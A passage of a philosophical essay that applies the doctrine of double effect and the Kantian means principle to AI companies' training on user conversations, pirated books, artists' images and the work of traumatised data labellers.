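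Even with Quinn's restriction, minor wrongs are a problem for the doctrine. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) describe Jack, who is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam overhearing. Jack makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam sets off, and a drunk driver hits his car and kills him. Jack has infringed Sam's right not to be deceived and has involved him in a scheme that led to his death, but he hardly resembles a terror bomber.

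One repair would count only harms that come from the exact feature of the involvement that the agent needed. This would exclude the harm to Sam on the road, because Jack needed him only to be out of the library. But Fischer and colleagues point out that this repair would excuse the terror bomber again, because he needed the civilians only to look dead. A simpler repair is to require that the agent foresee the harm, as double effect has traditionally done, since Jack foresaw nothing worse than a wasted trip.

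### Tadros, Ramakrishnan and Alexander

Victor Tadros, in *The Ends of Harm* (2011), makes the same exceptions to the means principle as Quong, for consent and for an existing duty. But he bases the principle on a person's right to set her own ends, even if other ends would do more good.

His main example is punishment. A state that locks up a burglar to deter other burglars harms one person as a means of protecting others, and locking up an innocent person might deter them just as well. Walen explains that Tadros thinks the burglar is different because offenders acquire duties through their crimes and the state may enforce those duties. Walen accepts that people may harm someone to stop a threat that person wrongfully created, but he finds it harder to accept that the state may harm an offender after the crime to protect different victims. The legal philosopher Alexander (2012) also rejected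 this defence of punishment in *Can Self-Defense Justify Punishment?* and called Tadros's account of the means principle defective.

*Response to Blumenson* (Tadros 2015) equates the constraint on compelling some people to provide for others with the constraint on using them for others' good. If I force a stranger at gunpoint to jump in front of a trolley, I make her act for my end, whereas if I throw her in front of it, I bypass her will and use only her body. Tadros concedes that the two acts differ, and that forcing someone to destroy herself may be especially bad, but he thinks throwing her is normally wrong for much the same reason. A critic can agree that throwing her is wrong and still ask why it is worse than killing her as a side effect, which also bypasses her will. Tadros would have to answer that throwing her, unlike killing her as a side effect, makes her serve an end she never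 chose.

*The Scope of the Means Principle* interprets Ramakrishnan's *Treating People as Tools* (2016) as arguing that a person's claim to be saved is weaker if others can save her only by using somebody else. This would explain why Sarah should catch Billy when he slides towards the trolley. Five people's claims would ordinarily outweigh his, but they count for less when only his body can save them.

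Ramakrishnan's best-known case challenges Quong's test of whether a plan could succeed in the victim's absence. Waldo has enough medicine to cure either Archibald or five other patients. The five are in a room that Waldo can enter only because Archibald's legs happen to be holding the door open. Waldo could not reach them without Archibald, so the test seems to imply that he would be using Archibald by treating them, but almost nobody would say that he acts wrongly.

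Quong replies that Waldo does not harm Archibald but merely fails to save him, and that a failure to save counts only if the victim had a right to be saved. But *The Scope of the Means Principle* points out that this reply would also excuse Sarah, since Billy's claim to rescue competes with the claims of five people just as Archibald's does. The better conclusion is that how a person contributes to a plan matters, as well as whether the plan depends on them. Billy's body would stop the trolley by taking the blow that paralyses him, whereas Archibald's legs hold the door but his illness and lack of medicine do not help save the five.

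Larry Alexander's version of the principle covers people's labour, talents and property as well as their bodies. Roughly, other people may not use any of these for their own projects without the owner's consent. Someone who forces a locksmith to open a door uses her labour and skill even if he never touches her. Alexander connects the principle with self-ownership, the idea that people have the kind of rights over themselves that owners have over things.

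### Whose intention, and whose wrench?

Quinn and Tadros hold that using someone requires an intention to use them, while Alexander and Quong hold that it does not.

The case of the passer-by with the donor card is good evidence for Quinn and Tadros, since her conduct would have looked the same if she had walked away out of fear. *The Scope of the Means Principle* makes the same argument with a version of the case on the ice in which Sarah would lose an arm by catching Billy. She may let him go to save her arm, but letting him go seems wrong if she was ready to lose the arm and does it so that his body will stop the trolley. Walen, however, finds it implausible that a bystander who diverts a trolley from five people to one becomes a murderer because he hates the one.

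The other disagreement is over whether to include belongings. Quong argues for including them with two cases in which Albert and Betty are drowning. Albert does nothing wrong if he reaches a piece of driftwood first and Betty drowns, but he does wrong if he takes the life jacket she is wearing. Quong thinks this is the same kind of wrong as pushing her in front of a trolley.

The extension has some odd results. Suppose a bystander can divert a trolley away from five people and towards Barry, but only by using Barry's wrench. On Quong's view, this would be as bad as throwing Barry onto the track. *The Scope of the Means Principle* adds a harder version in which the trolley threatens fifteen people. The bystander can divert it towards Barry with Barry's wrench, or towards three other people with a branch that nobody owns. If using the wrench counts as using Barry, the bystander may kill the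 three but not Barry, simply because Barry owns the wrench.

That is difficult to believe. But belongings may still count in some cases. Betty drowns because she has lost her life jacket, whereas Barry does not die from losing his wrench, since a wrench borrowed from someone else would have killed him too. Taking people's belongings seems closest to using their bodies when the taking itself harms them.

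The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* leaves open whether using someone's cells or social media activity counts as using that person. A company that trains AI on user data, copied works or labellers' judgements needs an answer to that question.

### Kant and consent

Much of this writing goes back to Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, the command to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" is important because people can use each other without doing anything wrong, as waiters and customers do when one wants tips and the other wants dinner.

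Even innocent use is hard to define. A runner who enjoys a stranger's singing benefits from the stranger without using him. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child does something to the spectator for a purpose, but she treats him as an obstacle, much as Quinn's surgeon treats the fetus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more careful definition, on which an agent uses another person if she intentionally does something to or with him for an end and intends his presence or participation to help achieve it. On this definition, the usher does not use the spectator, because she does not intend his presence to help her reach the child.

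To explain when use becomes mere use, Kantians usually start with Kant's example of a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he does not intend to keep. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment. The philosopher Onora O'Neill developed the remark into a test of possible consent. People must have a genuine chance to refuse, so that they could stop or change what is happening by withholding their cooperation. Deception and coercion fail the test because they remove that chance.

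But people also cannot stop many harmless or admirable acts by refusing consent. A jogger who has collapsed in a park cannot refuse resuscitation, and a suspect cannot prevent a lawful arrest by declining to cooperate. A related view holds that it is wrong to prevent people from choosing whether to contribute to one's end. This view has trouble with a case in which lost hikers, too embarrassed to ask for help, secretly follow a stranger down a mountain. He has no chance to choose whether to guide them, but they do not seem to have wronged him.

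Pauline Kleingeld proposed a test of actual consent instead. An agent uses someone merely as a means unless, as a matter of principle, she makes the use conditional on that person's genuine consent. The test handles well the difficult case of a dictator who selects prisoners for dangerous medical experiments, one of whom happens to be willing. The dictator still uses him merely as a means, because she would have gone ahead whatever he said. The jogger remains a problem, since the rescuer cannot wait for his consent. Kleingeld replies that the rescuer does not use the jogger at all, but the rescuer's plan to save the jogger depends on his being there.

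Melissa Fahmy's 2022 duty-based account avoids the problem by giving consent a smaller role. On her view, X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and in doing so violates a duty that X owes to Y. Consent can release people from some of these duties, such as the duty not to take another person's money, but not from others. Enslaving a man wrongs him even if he agreed to it. Reviving the jogger violates neither sort of duty, so the rescuer does not use him merely as a means.

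The drawback is that we have to know what people owe one another before we can tell whether anyone has been used merely as a means. Fahmy accepts this and derives the duties from the other half of Kant's formula, the command to treat humanity as an end. *The Permissibility of Deterrence* goes further and argues that the most plausible statement of the formula does not mention treating people merely as a means.

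Quong's principle also depends on earlier moral conclusions, because it presupposes an account of what rightfully belongs to whom. Someone who complains of being used therefore usually has to show that the other party needed their permission, or had a duty not to use them in that way even with permission.

### A grenade, an operation and a request for directions

Traditional accounts of double effect say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades foresees his death but does not intend it. Shelly Kagan asks us to imagine that another soldier shoves him onto it. We would certainly say that the second soldier intended the harm, even though he did it to save the others. The body stops the blast in the same way in both cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Quinn's account counts the volunteer's act as direct agency too, so it cannot call his death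 a side effect to explain why the act is permissible.

Theories about using people can explain the difference by consent, since the soldier chose to shield his comrades and the man who was shoved did not. This explanation is harder for strict Kantians to accept, because Kant held that people have a duty not to kill themselves, and Fahmy argues that consent does not generally permit others to kill us for their own ends. But Kant left open whether a man with rabies may kill himself to avoid hurting anyone in his madness, and the soldier's sacrifice seems at least as easy to defend.

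Risky surgery raises a different difficulty. A surgeon whose operation kills one patient in ten deliberately involves each patient in something that may kill him, and she can't operate without him. He can consent if he is awake, and if he is unconscious, the surgeon can appeal to his own purposes, which presumably include staying alive. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, observes that when we benefit people as a means, we normally affect them in ways that help them achieve their own ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it implausible that a doctor who treats someone to save his life is using him at all. But if the surgeon chose a more dangerous technique on an unconscious patient because she wanted to learn it, she could appeal to neither his consent nor his purposes.

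Asking a stranger for directions is clearly using her, because the plan is to benefit from what she knows. Answering takes her a few seconds and infringes no right. If she steps back to point at the station and a cyclist hits her, the man who asked is in the same position as the innocent nephew. The case would be different if he had asked her to step into a lane where he expected a bicycle, so that he could see whether its brakes worked.

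### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, and would in principle kill one person to save five. Chappell (2023), in *The Mere Means Objection*, denies that this treats the one merely as a means. A utilitarian would give up other valuable things, including some of her own interests, to spare him, which nobody would do for a mere tool. His well-being counts as much as anyone else's, and he is killed only because the five together have more at stake.

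Chappell compares the victim to someone who draws the short straw when friends decide who will do an unpleasant chore. The result is bad for him, but he received the same consideration as everybody else in the draw.

This reply is right in part, because it is a mistake to accuse utilitarians of thinking that people have no value of their own. That point also weakens one reading of Quinn, which locates the wrong of direct agency in the agent's attitude towards the victim. A utilitarian who hates what she is doing and would gladly take the victim's place may not have that attitude. Reibetanz raises a further problem by describing a surgeon who sees nothing wrong in killing a patient for his organs, and who refrains only because a senior colleague with influence over the surgeon's promotion would disapprove. The surgeon's attitude is as bad as it could be, but he is plainly right to leave the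 patient alone. So a bad attitude cannot be what makes an act wrong.

A defender of the means principle should say instead that the objection is about who may decide what happens to a person. Even if my neighbour values my life as highly as his own, and offered his own kidney first but learned that it did not match, he has no right to take one of mine while I sleep and give it away. The friends who drew straws had presumably agreed to do so. If they had entered a passing stranger in the draw without asking him, equal odds would not have obliged him to do the chore.

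This answer also shows when a choice does not violate the principle. Chappell describes an emergency in which there is enough medicine for two dying children or for one dying pharmacist, who would then make more in time to save three other children. Frances Kamm argued that choosing the pharmacist for her usefulness treats the people passed over merely as means. Chappell replies that the choice would be the same if a machine could copy the medicine, and that the three other children deserve equal weight. Whether or not the choice is fair, nobody uses the two children, because the plan would have worked just as well if they had been in another city.

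Chappell could still say that the appeal to a person's authority over himself begs the question. When Kantians accuse utilitarians of failing to respect the one, utilitarians can reply that Kantians fail to give the five their full weight, and neither accusation will persuade anyone who does not already share the theory behind it. That objection is fair, and it means that the means principle depends heavily on particular cases, such as Billy on the ice and the donor card, where equal concern for everyone does not seem to settle what may be done to one person. Tadros does not need those cases to support an absolute ban, because he agrees with the utilitarian that one person may be killed to save a million and disagrees only when the number saved is much smaller, such as two.

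## User data, copied works and data labelling

Companies make language models and their safeguards from other people's conversations, books and pictures, and from the judgements of paid workers. This harms some of those people, and the harm is usually of no use to anyone. Under a strict reading of double effect, it therefore tends to count as a side effect. It may still be wrong under the means principle, because the companies need the people or their work.

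### The library and the borrowed book

In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) apply Mangan's four conditions to data that a system uses without consent. They built a program that chooses between actions by comparing how each might look afterwards, and tried it on the example of an automated university library. A student logs on the night before a test, and the system finds that everyone else on the course has borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which means using the other students' records, or make no recommendation. In this example, recommending the book raises the student's chance of passing from 30 to 54 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk that the other students find out their records were used.

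When the program weighed only results, its choice depended on how bad that discovery would be. It recommended the book if the discovery was as bad as a pass was good, but not if it was five times as bad. Kolker and colleagues then added a ban on misusing data, which stopped the program from recommending the book. They support the ban partly with double effect. They say that using the students' data without consent is bad and that helping the student to pass is good. Since the library needs the bad effect to get the good one, the recommendation breaks Mangan's third condition.

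This argument assumes too quickly that needing the data means needing the harm. The library needs the records, but it does not need the other students to be unwilling. If they had all agreed beforehand, it would recommend the same book with the same chance of success. It also gains nothing if they find out and feel cheated. By the removal test, their resentment and loss of privacy are side effects.

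Kolker and colleagues could reply that the bad effect is the unauthorised use itself, whatever the students feel about it. But then the recommendation already fails Mangan's first condition, that the act be good or at least indifferent in itself, and the third condition isn't needed to rule it out.

The means principle supports their conclusion better. The library could not make its recommendation without the other students and their records, and those students neither agreed to help nor had a duty to. If the borrowing records belong to the students in the relevant sense, the library is using the students, even though their annoyance does not help it. That use may not matter much, because a record of borrowing a textbook is not very private.

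### Conversations with chatbots

People tell chatbots things that are much more private. Anthropic used to promise not to train its models on consumers' conversations unless the user had opted in or reported the conversation, or the company had flagged it for a safety review. In August 2025 it changed the default. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked users of the Free, Pro and Max plans whether the company could train on their new and resumed chats. It would keep the data for five years if they agreed, and for 30 days, as before, if they refused. After 8 October they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

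Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate. *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), describes a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training that was on by default.

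Anthropic explains in *How long do you store my data?* that if a user opts out later, their data remain in models it has already trained and in training runs under way. The opt-out does not cover flagged conversations. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of companies' terms, shows that this exception survived the policy's revision in July 2026. The exception lets Anthropic use flagged conversations to detect harmful content, enforce its rules or "advance AI safety research", whereas the older promise mentioned detection and enforcement but not research. Anthropic assures users in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that they can control whether their conversations improve its models, which is true of most conversations but not of flagged ones.

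OpenAI also trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, this improves its models' general capabilities and safety. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, the company may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Neither company trains on business customers' data unless those customers agree.

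Some of these conversations train safeguards directly. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much insulin would kill an adult, because a patient has just injected too much. A filter flags her question, a reviewer sees that she means no harm, and the company trains the next filter on the conversation so that it won't make the same mistake. In 2025, Anthropic gave this as a reason for users to share their data, saying it would make detection more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. People who are wrongly flagged don't help the filter catch anyone at the time, but their conversations help the company catch people later if it trains on them.

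The nurse's embarrassment and the risk that a stranger will learn about her patient do not improve the new filter, so the harm to her is a side effect on a strict reading of double effect. But the company reused her conversation because it was useful for training the filter. If her loss of privacy is more than the recording itself, this is harmful use unless she agreed to it or had a duty to contribute. A fraudster whose messages train the same filter has a much weaker complaint, because he helped create the threat that the filter is meant to stop and so may well have such a duty.

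Monitoring people's data is different from training on it. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require business customers who wanted its most capable models, the Mythos class, to let it keep their prompts and Claude's answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A bank whose staff send ordinary requests does not help Anthropic find that attacker, who would be easier to find without the bank's traffic. The bank is therefore like the civilians near the tactical bomber's target, and its loss of confidentiality is a side effect even on Quong's view, unless the system uses the bank's own traffic to learn what normal behaviour looks like.

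A side effect still has to meet the minimisation condition. Anthropic had called its data retention requirement essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, while admitting that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a rival system that would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without exposing what customers had written. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its requirement under pressure from customers. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms had been unable to use the models, and that Microsoft had restricted them internally.

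Anthropic worked with more than 100 companies on a replacement, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage, automated systems search them for signs of misuse, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November, business customers could keep their prompts and responses on their own servers.

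If the replacement detects attacks as well as Anthropic says, the company could have protected the public with less intrusion from the start. Consumers have gained nothing from it so far. OpenAI's system does not cover individual ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic built its own for enterprises. This is partly because few individuals have cloud storage where they could keep such logs. Individuals also have far less bargaining power than a bank, though what they tell a chatbot may be just as private.

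### Data that improve the product

Most conversations used in training are less directly connected to safety. For example, a programmer might correct Claude's coding mistakes, which helps the next model write better code and attract more paying customers, and some of their money then funds safety research. In 2025 Anthropic asked users for a single permission to use their conversations to improve both its safeguards and its models' coding, analysis and reasoning, so users could not choose to help only with the safeguards.

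Using something to reach a goal makes it a means rather than a side effect, even if it contributes only indirectly. Somebody who steals a van to carry patients to hospital uses the owner's property, and so does somebody who steals it, sells it and gives the hospital the money. What the programmer produced that evening is like the van, because the company needs it. An injury to a chatbot customer is different if it adds nothing to the company's income.

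But the longer route weakens the justification. A company that uses a conversation to train a filter can point to the people the filter will protect, but if it uses the conversation to improve a product, it can point only to the share of the extra income that reaches safety work, which outsiders usually can't see. The connection to safety is even less direct with advertising. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI revised its US privacy policy in April to cover sharing user information with marketing partners for ad targeting, and that it had an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year. OpenAI says it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. Still, people whose data help sell advertising contribute to safety only if OpenAI spends some of the proceeds on safety work.

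Tae Wan Kim and Nicholas Vincent argue that technology companies should recognise users as workers. Miller, in *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, reports their complaint that these companies treat human data like horse manure. They reject the defence a company might offer, that it takes nothing from users because it collects only what they leave behind. If they are right, Alexander's version of the means principle applies, since it covers people's labour as well as their bodies. The programmer's evening of corrections looks like work. Somebody who asks for a recipe is harder to describe as a worker, although the request is still theirs and may reveal that they have diabetes.

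### Books from shops and books from pirates

Authors usually have no account with the company that copies their books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, held that the training was fair use, the exception in American copyright law for certain unlicensed copying, because it turned the books into something very different. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many rival books. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off their bindings and scan the pages. But he held that fair use did not excuse downloading more than seven million copies from pirate libraries to keep for general use, as Anthropic had done.

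Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files.

The law's division does not match either moral principle. Fair use depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, and an author's refusal does not settle it. Under the means principle, consent matters whenever the company uses something the author still has a claim to. Selling a copy gives up part of that claim. Someone who buys a second-hand cookbook may cook from it for a charity dinner without asking the author. Whether someone who buys a novel may train a model on it depends on what the author still owns after the sale, and neither Quong nor Alexander can settle that without a theory of intellectual property.

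The pirated copies are an easier case for the means principle, because Anthropic had not bought them. They are slightly harder for double effect. Most harm to authors does nothing for the model, which learns as much from a novel whether or not its author is doing well. But downloading the books saved Anthropic the price of buying them, and some of that money would otherwise have gone to authors. If a benefactor had secretly made up the authors' losses, Anthropic would have saved just as much, so the loss still counts as a side effect under the removal test, though it is a much closer call than the nurse's embarrassment.

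The safety goal could in principle excuse taking property. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think he may do this if he pays the owner afterwards. Anthropic might say that safety research requires a frontier model, which requires books, and that it has now paid. But the hiker had no time to find the owner and no other shelter. Anthropic could have bought many of the books, and later did buy and scan millions, so its case for taking pirated copies is weak even if the research was urgent.

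### Is AI art theft?

Goetze (2024) argues in *AI Art is Theft* that companies steal artists' labour when they train image generators on pictures without permission. The argument draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people own themselves and their labour, and so come to own the things they mix their labour with. An artist who turns common materials such as stories and techniques into a picture therefore owns the picture. On this view, a developer who trains a model on it without permission is like a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain and has no right to the cake, however much work went into it. Goetze sets aside other meanings of theft. Nobody has taken a physical painting, and image generators only occasionally reproduce a picture closely enough to count as copying it. Imitating a living artist's style can do real damage, but human beginners do that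 too.

The comparison with grain has a weakness, because the farmer loses the grain and the artist keeps the picture. Human artists also learn from one another's pictures without asking. Goetze replies that theft doesn't require a loss, only that someone use what belongs to another person without consent. Artists give general consent to other people's learning from work they have posted, because this is an established norm among them. Until recently, most of them did not know that anyone was collecting their work to train models. Goetze compares them to people who tell Facebook about themselves to keep up with friends, and then find that the company uses the information for advertising. Where no norm permits the use, the developer has to ask, and a developer who doesn't may be treating the artist merely as a means.

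This is close to the means principle, and it explains how someone can wrong an artist who still has every picture she ever made. Goetze also makes a different complaint, that image generators take artists' work and income, and that royalties would not fix this because the generators produce so many pictures so quickly. One widely used training set contains nearly five billion captioned pictures. If a developer removed one illustrator's pictures from it, a generator trained on the rest would be about as good and would take about as many of her clients. Most of her lost income therefore comes from competition with the generator, not from the use of her own pictures.

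Artists as a group can connect the two complaints, because nobody could have built the generator if all of them had been left out. Occasionally one artist can do so alone. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, to a prompt produced high-quality scenes. Rutkowski reported a drop in commissions, and the company behind the generator disabled the feature after he objected. The harm he describes came from the use of his own work, but his lost commissions did not help the company, which would have been just as successful if he had kept all his clients. This is therefore a case of harmful use, not of harm as a means.

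Goetze's appeal to norms has another difficulty. If artists' rights depend on what they expect when they post a picture, companies might weaken those rights by announcing that they will train on everything. The natural answer is that people don't accept a practice just by hearing about it. An example in Bozenhard's *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026) supports this answer. Meta trains its AI on public posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. Artists who dislike this can leave Instagram, but many need it to reach an audience.

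Bozenhard is replying to another philosopher, James McIntyre, not to Goetze. McIntyre wants creators to be able to restrict AI training without restricting human learning. His preferred argument is that a website's owner may ban software that collects its contents, much as an art gallery may ban photography. Bozenhard agrees with the aim but objects that this argument gives the right to the gallery, not the artist. A few famous artists can bargain with galleries and platforms, but the rest have to accept their terms.

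Bozenhard proposes a different basis, "inspirational responsibility", by which he means that people are answerable for how they draw on other people's work. We can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer and blame a plagiarist, but an AI model cannot be held responsible for anything. Bozenhard thinks this difference could justify restricting AI training without restricting human learning, although he admits he has not yet worked out what property right would follow.

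The proposal misidentifies the difference. Although a model can't answer for its training, the people who chose the data can. Bozenhard considers this reply and worries that so many people would share the responsibility that there would be too much of it. But people who share responsibility are still responsible. For example, Anthropic paid the Bartz settlement without a judge first having to decide whether Claude was answerable. For the means principle, how a model learns matters much less than the difference between a company that copies millions of works to build a product and a person who reads some of them.

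### Reading violent text so that a model can refuse it

Workers who label violent and sexual material are the hardest case for a company that cites safety, because the same work that injures them directly serves the safety goal.

In the best-known example, Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a contractor in Kenya, beginning in November 2021. Workers there labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture so that OpenAI could train a detector for such material and build it into ChatGPT. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Four of them told Time that the work had scarred them mentally. Sama ended the contract early, and some of the workers lost their jobs. Ankers Brailsford notes in *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited* that Sama was founded to offer people in developing countries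 work in place of aid.

Annotators elsewhere have continued to make similar complaints. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, interviewed annotators whose employers had them label pornographic audio. One, Li Wenyan, called the task oppressive and said repeated listening had made her and her colleagues feel physically unwell. Another, Wen Tian, was pregnant when she got explicit recordings to label, and the voices made her sick. Her employer told her few other tasks were available, and she eventually had to take low-paid leave.

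In January 2025 a group of contractors sued Scale AI, a San Francisco data-labelling company, alleging that tasks about violence and abuse had damaged their mental health and that the company had misled them about the work when it recruited them. Scale said that it warned workers about sensitive content and let them opt out. In May 2025 the Los Angeles Times reported a suit accusing another San Francisco company, Surge AI, of misclassifying its data labellers as independent contractors. This classification matters to an injured worker because independent contractors generally have to pay for their own sick leave.

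Suppose a worker in Nairobi reads 100 descriptions of abuse in a day, labels them accurately and has nightmares for months. OpenAI needs her labels to train the detector, and she can't label a passage without reading and understanding it. The reading injures her, but her nightmares don't improve the detector. If she had slept well, OpenAI would have received the same 100 labels, and perhaps better ones the next day. On a strict interpretation of double effect, then, her injury is a side effect of making ChatGPT safer.

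That result is hard to accept as final, and it is a strong reason to take harmful use seriously. The company sought out people to read this material, and its plan fails without them, whereas the tactical bomber would be glad to find the town empty. Quinn's definition of direct agency fits the case closely, even though the company's purpose is good, because the company deliberately involves the worker in something that serves that purpose and also hurts her.

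The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes such workers as a filter that absorbs violence and pornography so that users don't have to. Users are better off because someone has read the text, not because reading it hurt, even though the description might suggest that the harm itself moves from user to worker. A small exception is that a worker who has to judge how disturbing a passage is may rely partly on her own disgust. That momentary reaction could be useful, but the months of nightmares are not.

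Sticker (2026), in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, argues that Kant's ban on treating people merely as means can contribute to the ethics of language models, because AI may endanger the status of some workers as ends. He also thinks that being a means can be valuable, and that AI may make it harder for workers to contribute on their own terms. This second point is relevant to Sama, where labelling gave people an income and a part in making a widely used product safer. Not everyone who lost their job when the contract ended was better off. A company that replaces all its labellers with machines will no longer be using them as means, but the change may not benefit them.

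Sticker was responding to Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro, who had argued that students who have ChatGPT write their humanities essays violate a duty to cultivate their own humanity. He objected that their idea of humanity was ambiguous and that their argument would oblige every student to specialise in the humanities. He recommended looking at how AI users treat other people. In *Using AI, Using Humanity*, Aylsworth and Castro (2026) defend their original argument against all these points. The two approaches seem compatible. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay might both neglect her own education and benefit from the work of somebody whom a contractor had treated badly.

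### Consent, pay and a way to refuse

The means principle makes an exception for people who agree to the harm, so consent matters more when harm is a means than when it is a side effect. A labeller who knows what she will read and chooses to read it is still a means to building the detector, but she has made the company's end partly her own. Her employer may then give her work that it could not force on anyone. It must still keep her injuries as low as it reasonably can, for instance by limiting her hours with the worst material, because her consent to the risk does not cover unnecessary harm.

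Her agreement means little if she would lose her job by refusing. Wen Tian could refuse the explicit recordings only by going on low-paid leave. Freelance workers may have even less choice. A 2025 Pulitzer Center investigation into Mindrift, a platform that recruits people for AI training, found that it paid workers for each task they completed accurately and didn't guarantee them any work. Many waited weeks or months for a task. The right to decline a batch of violent material gives little protection to someone who has gone a month without pay. An effective opt-out would let workers move to other tasks at the same pay. If the allegations against Scale are true, its workers also lacked the information they needed, and the deception would undermine their consent even if they could have left at any time.

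Higher pay would address a different complaint. A worker paid $2 an hour can reasonably say that she bears most of the burden of building the detector and gets very little of the benefit. Paying her $30 an hour would largely resolve that complaint, and might cover treatment if she became ill, but it would not show that she had a real choice about what to read. Similarly, the Bartz settlement compensates authors for pirated copies, but it doesn't change the fact that nobody asked their permission.

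Chatbot users can refuse more easily than most workers, since they can turn training off and keep using the product, and this counts in the companies' favour. But Kleingeld's test requires a company to make its use of people conditional on their genuine consent, and a setting that is on by default doesn't show whether a user agreed or never noticed it. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote of users who "share" their content. It has since changed this to users who "allow" its use, but people who have never opened their settings still count as allowing it. If the setting were off by default, the companies would get less data but much better evidence of consent.

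Training on flagged conversations fails Kleingeld's test outright, because Anthropic may do it regardless of what the user has chosen. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that this includes training models for its Safeguards team. To justify this, Anthropic would have to argue that users have a duty to allow it. That is plausible for the fraudster. For the nurse, whose conversation was flagged by mistake, the company could compare the burden to jury service, which citizens owe one another and may not refuse. Her burden is probably lighter than jury service if the company removes her name and keeps the conversation secure. But a legislature imposes jury service on behalf of the public, whereas here the company would be deciding for itself what she owes.

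The nurse also can't consent for her patient, whose overdose is now described in the training data. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has made users responsible for having the necessary permission to share what they type, so the company can blame users who lack it. But the patient still hasn't agreed to anything, and nothing in the nurse's settings would let him refuse.

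## The case that intention does not decide what is permissible

A patient whose overdose ends up in a company's training data has the same complaint whether the company wanted the story for a safety filter or for a more profitable chatbot. Many philosophers hold more generally that the permissibility of an act depends on what it does to people and what could justify doing that to them, while intentions reveal the agent's character or the quality of their reasoning. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, defends the relevance of intention but concedes that double effect has probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. While editing the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he read submissions from junior philosophers who dismissed the doctrine in a footnote.

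### Thomson's pilot

Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot in a just war who asks whether he may bomb a military facility when the bombs will also destroy the children's hospital next to it. If double effect is right, she argues, the answer depends on his intention. He may drop the bombs if he would be aiming at the facility and merely foreseeing the children's deaths, but not if he would be killing the children to terrorise the enemy and merely foreseeing the loss of the facility. Thomson finds this absurd, and asks whether anyone really thinks the pilot should decide by "looking inward for the intention with which he would be dropping them". In her view, he ought to look at the facility, the hospital and the state of the war, which are the same whatever he intends.

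She makes the same point about a dying patient in great pain who wants a drug that will relieve the pain and also kill. A doctor who dislikes the patient and looks forward to the death with pleasure has a serious moral fault. But the patient should not have to wait until a kinder doctor comes on duty.

McMahan replies that nobody who cares about intention recommends introspection. People who want to act permissibly usually decide what is permissible before they form their intentions, so they would find no intention if they looked inward. The terror bomber, however, already has a plan, and he may want to know whether he can drop the bombs in order to terrorise the enemy. Thomson agrees that terrorising the enemy could not justify killing the children, and McMahan concludes that it would be impermissible to act for that reason.

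McMahan also explains how we can welcome an act that is wrong for the person who does it. A commander has correctly judged that destroying the facility justifies the loss of the hospital, and he has two pilots. One would fly for the right reason but would probably miss or be shot down. The other almost never misses, but would drop the bomb solely to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send the second pilot, although that pilot will act impermissibly. In a related criticism of Thomson's argument about the doctor, Walen argues that even if we may encourage an act whatever the intention behind it, it does not follow that someone may perform it with any intention.

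These replies keep the doctrine from being absurd, but they leave intention with a small role. On McMahan's own account, the pilot's aim matters a great deal to the pilot but very little to the commander. McMahan would even let 100 murders happen to prevent 100 accidental deaths and one broken leg, provided the murderers could do no further harm. A regulator deciding whether to stop a harmful product is in much the same position as the commander, and has little reason to ask what the executives intended unless the answer helps predict what they will do.

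### Scanlon on deciding and judging

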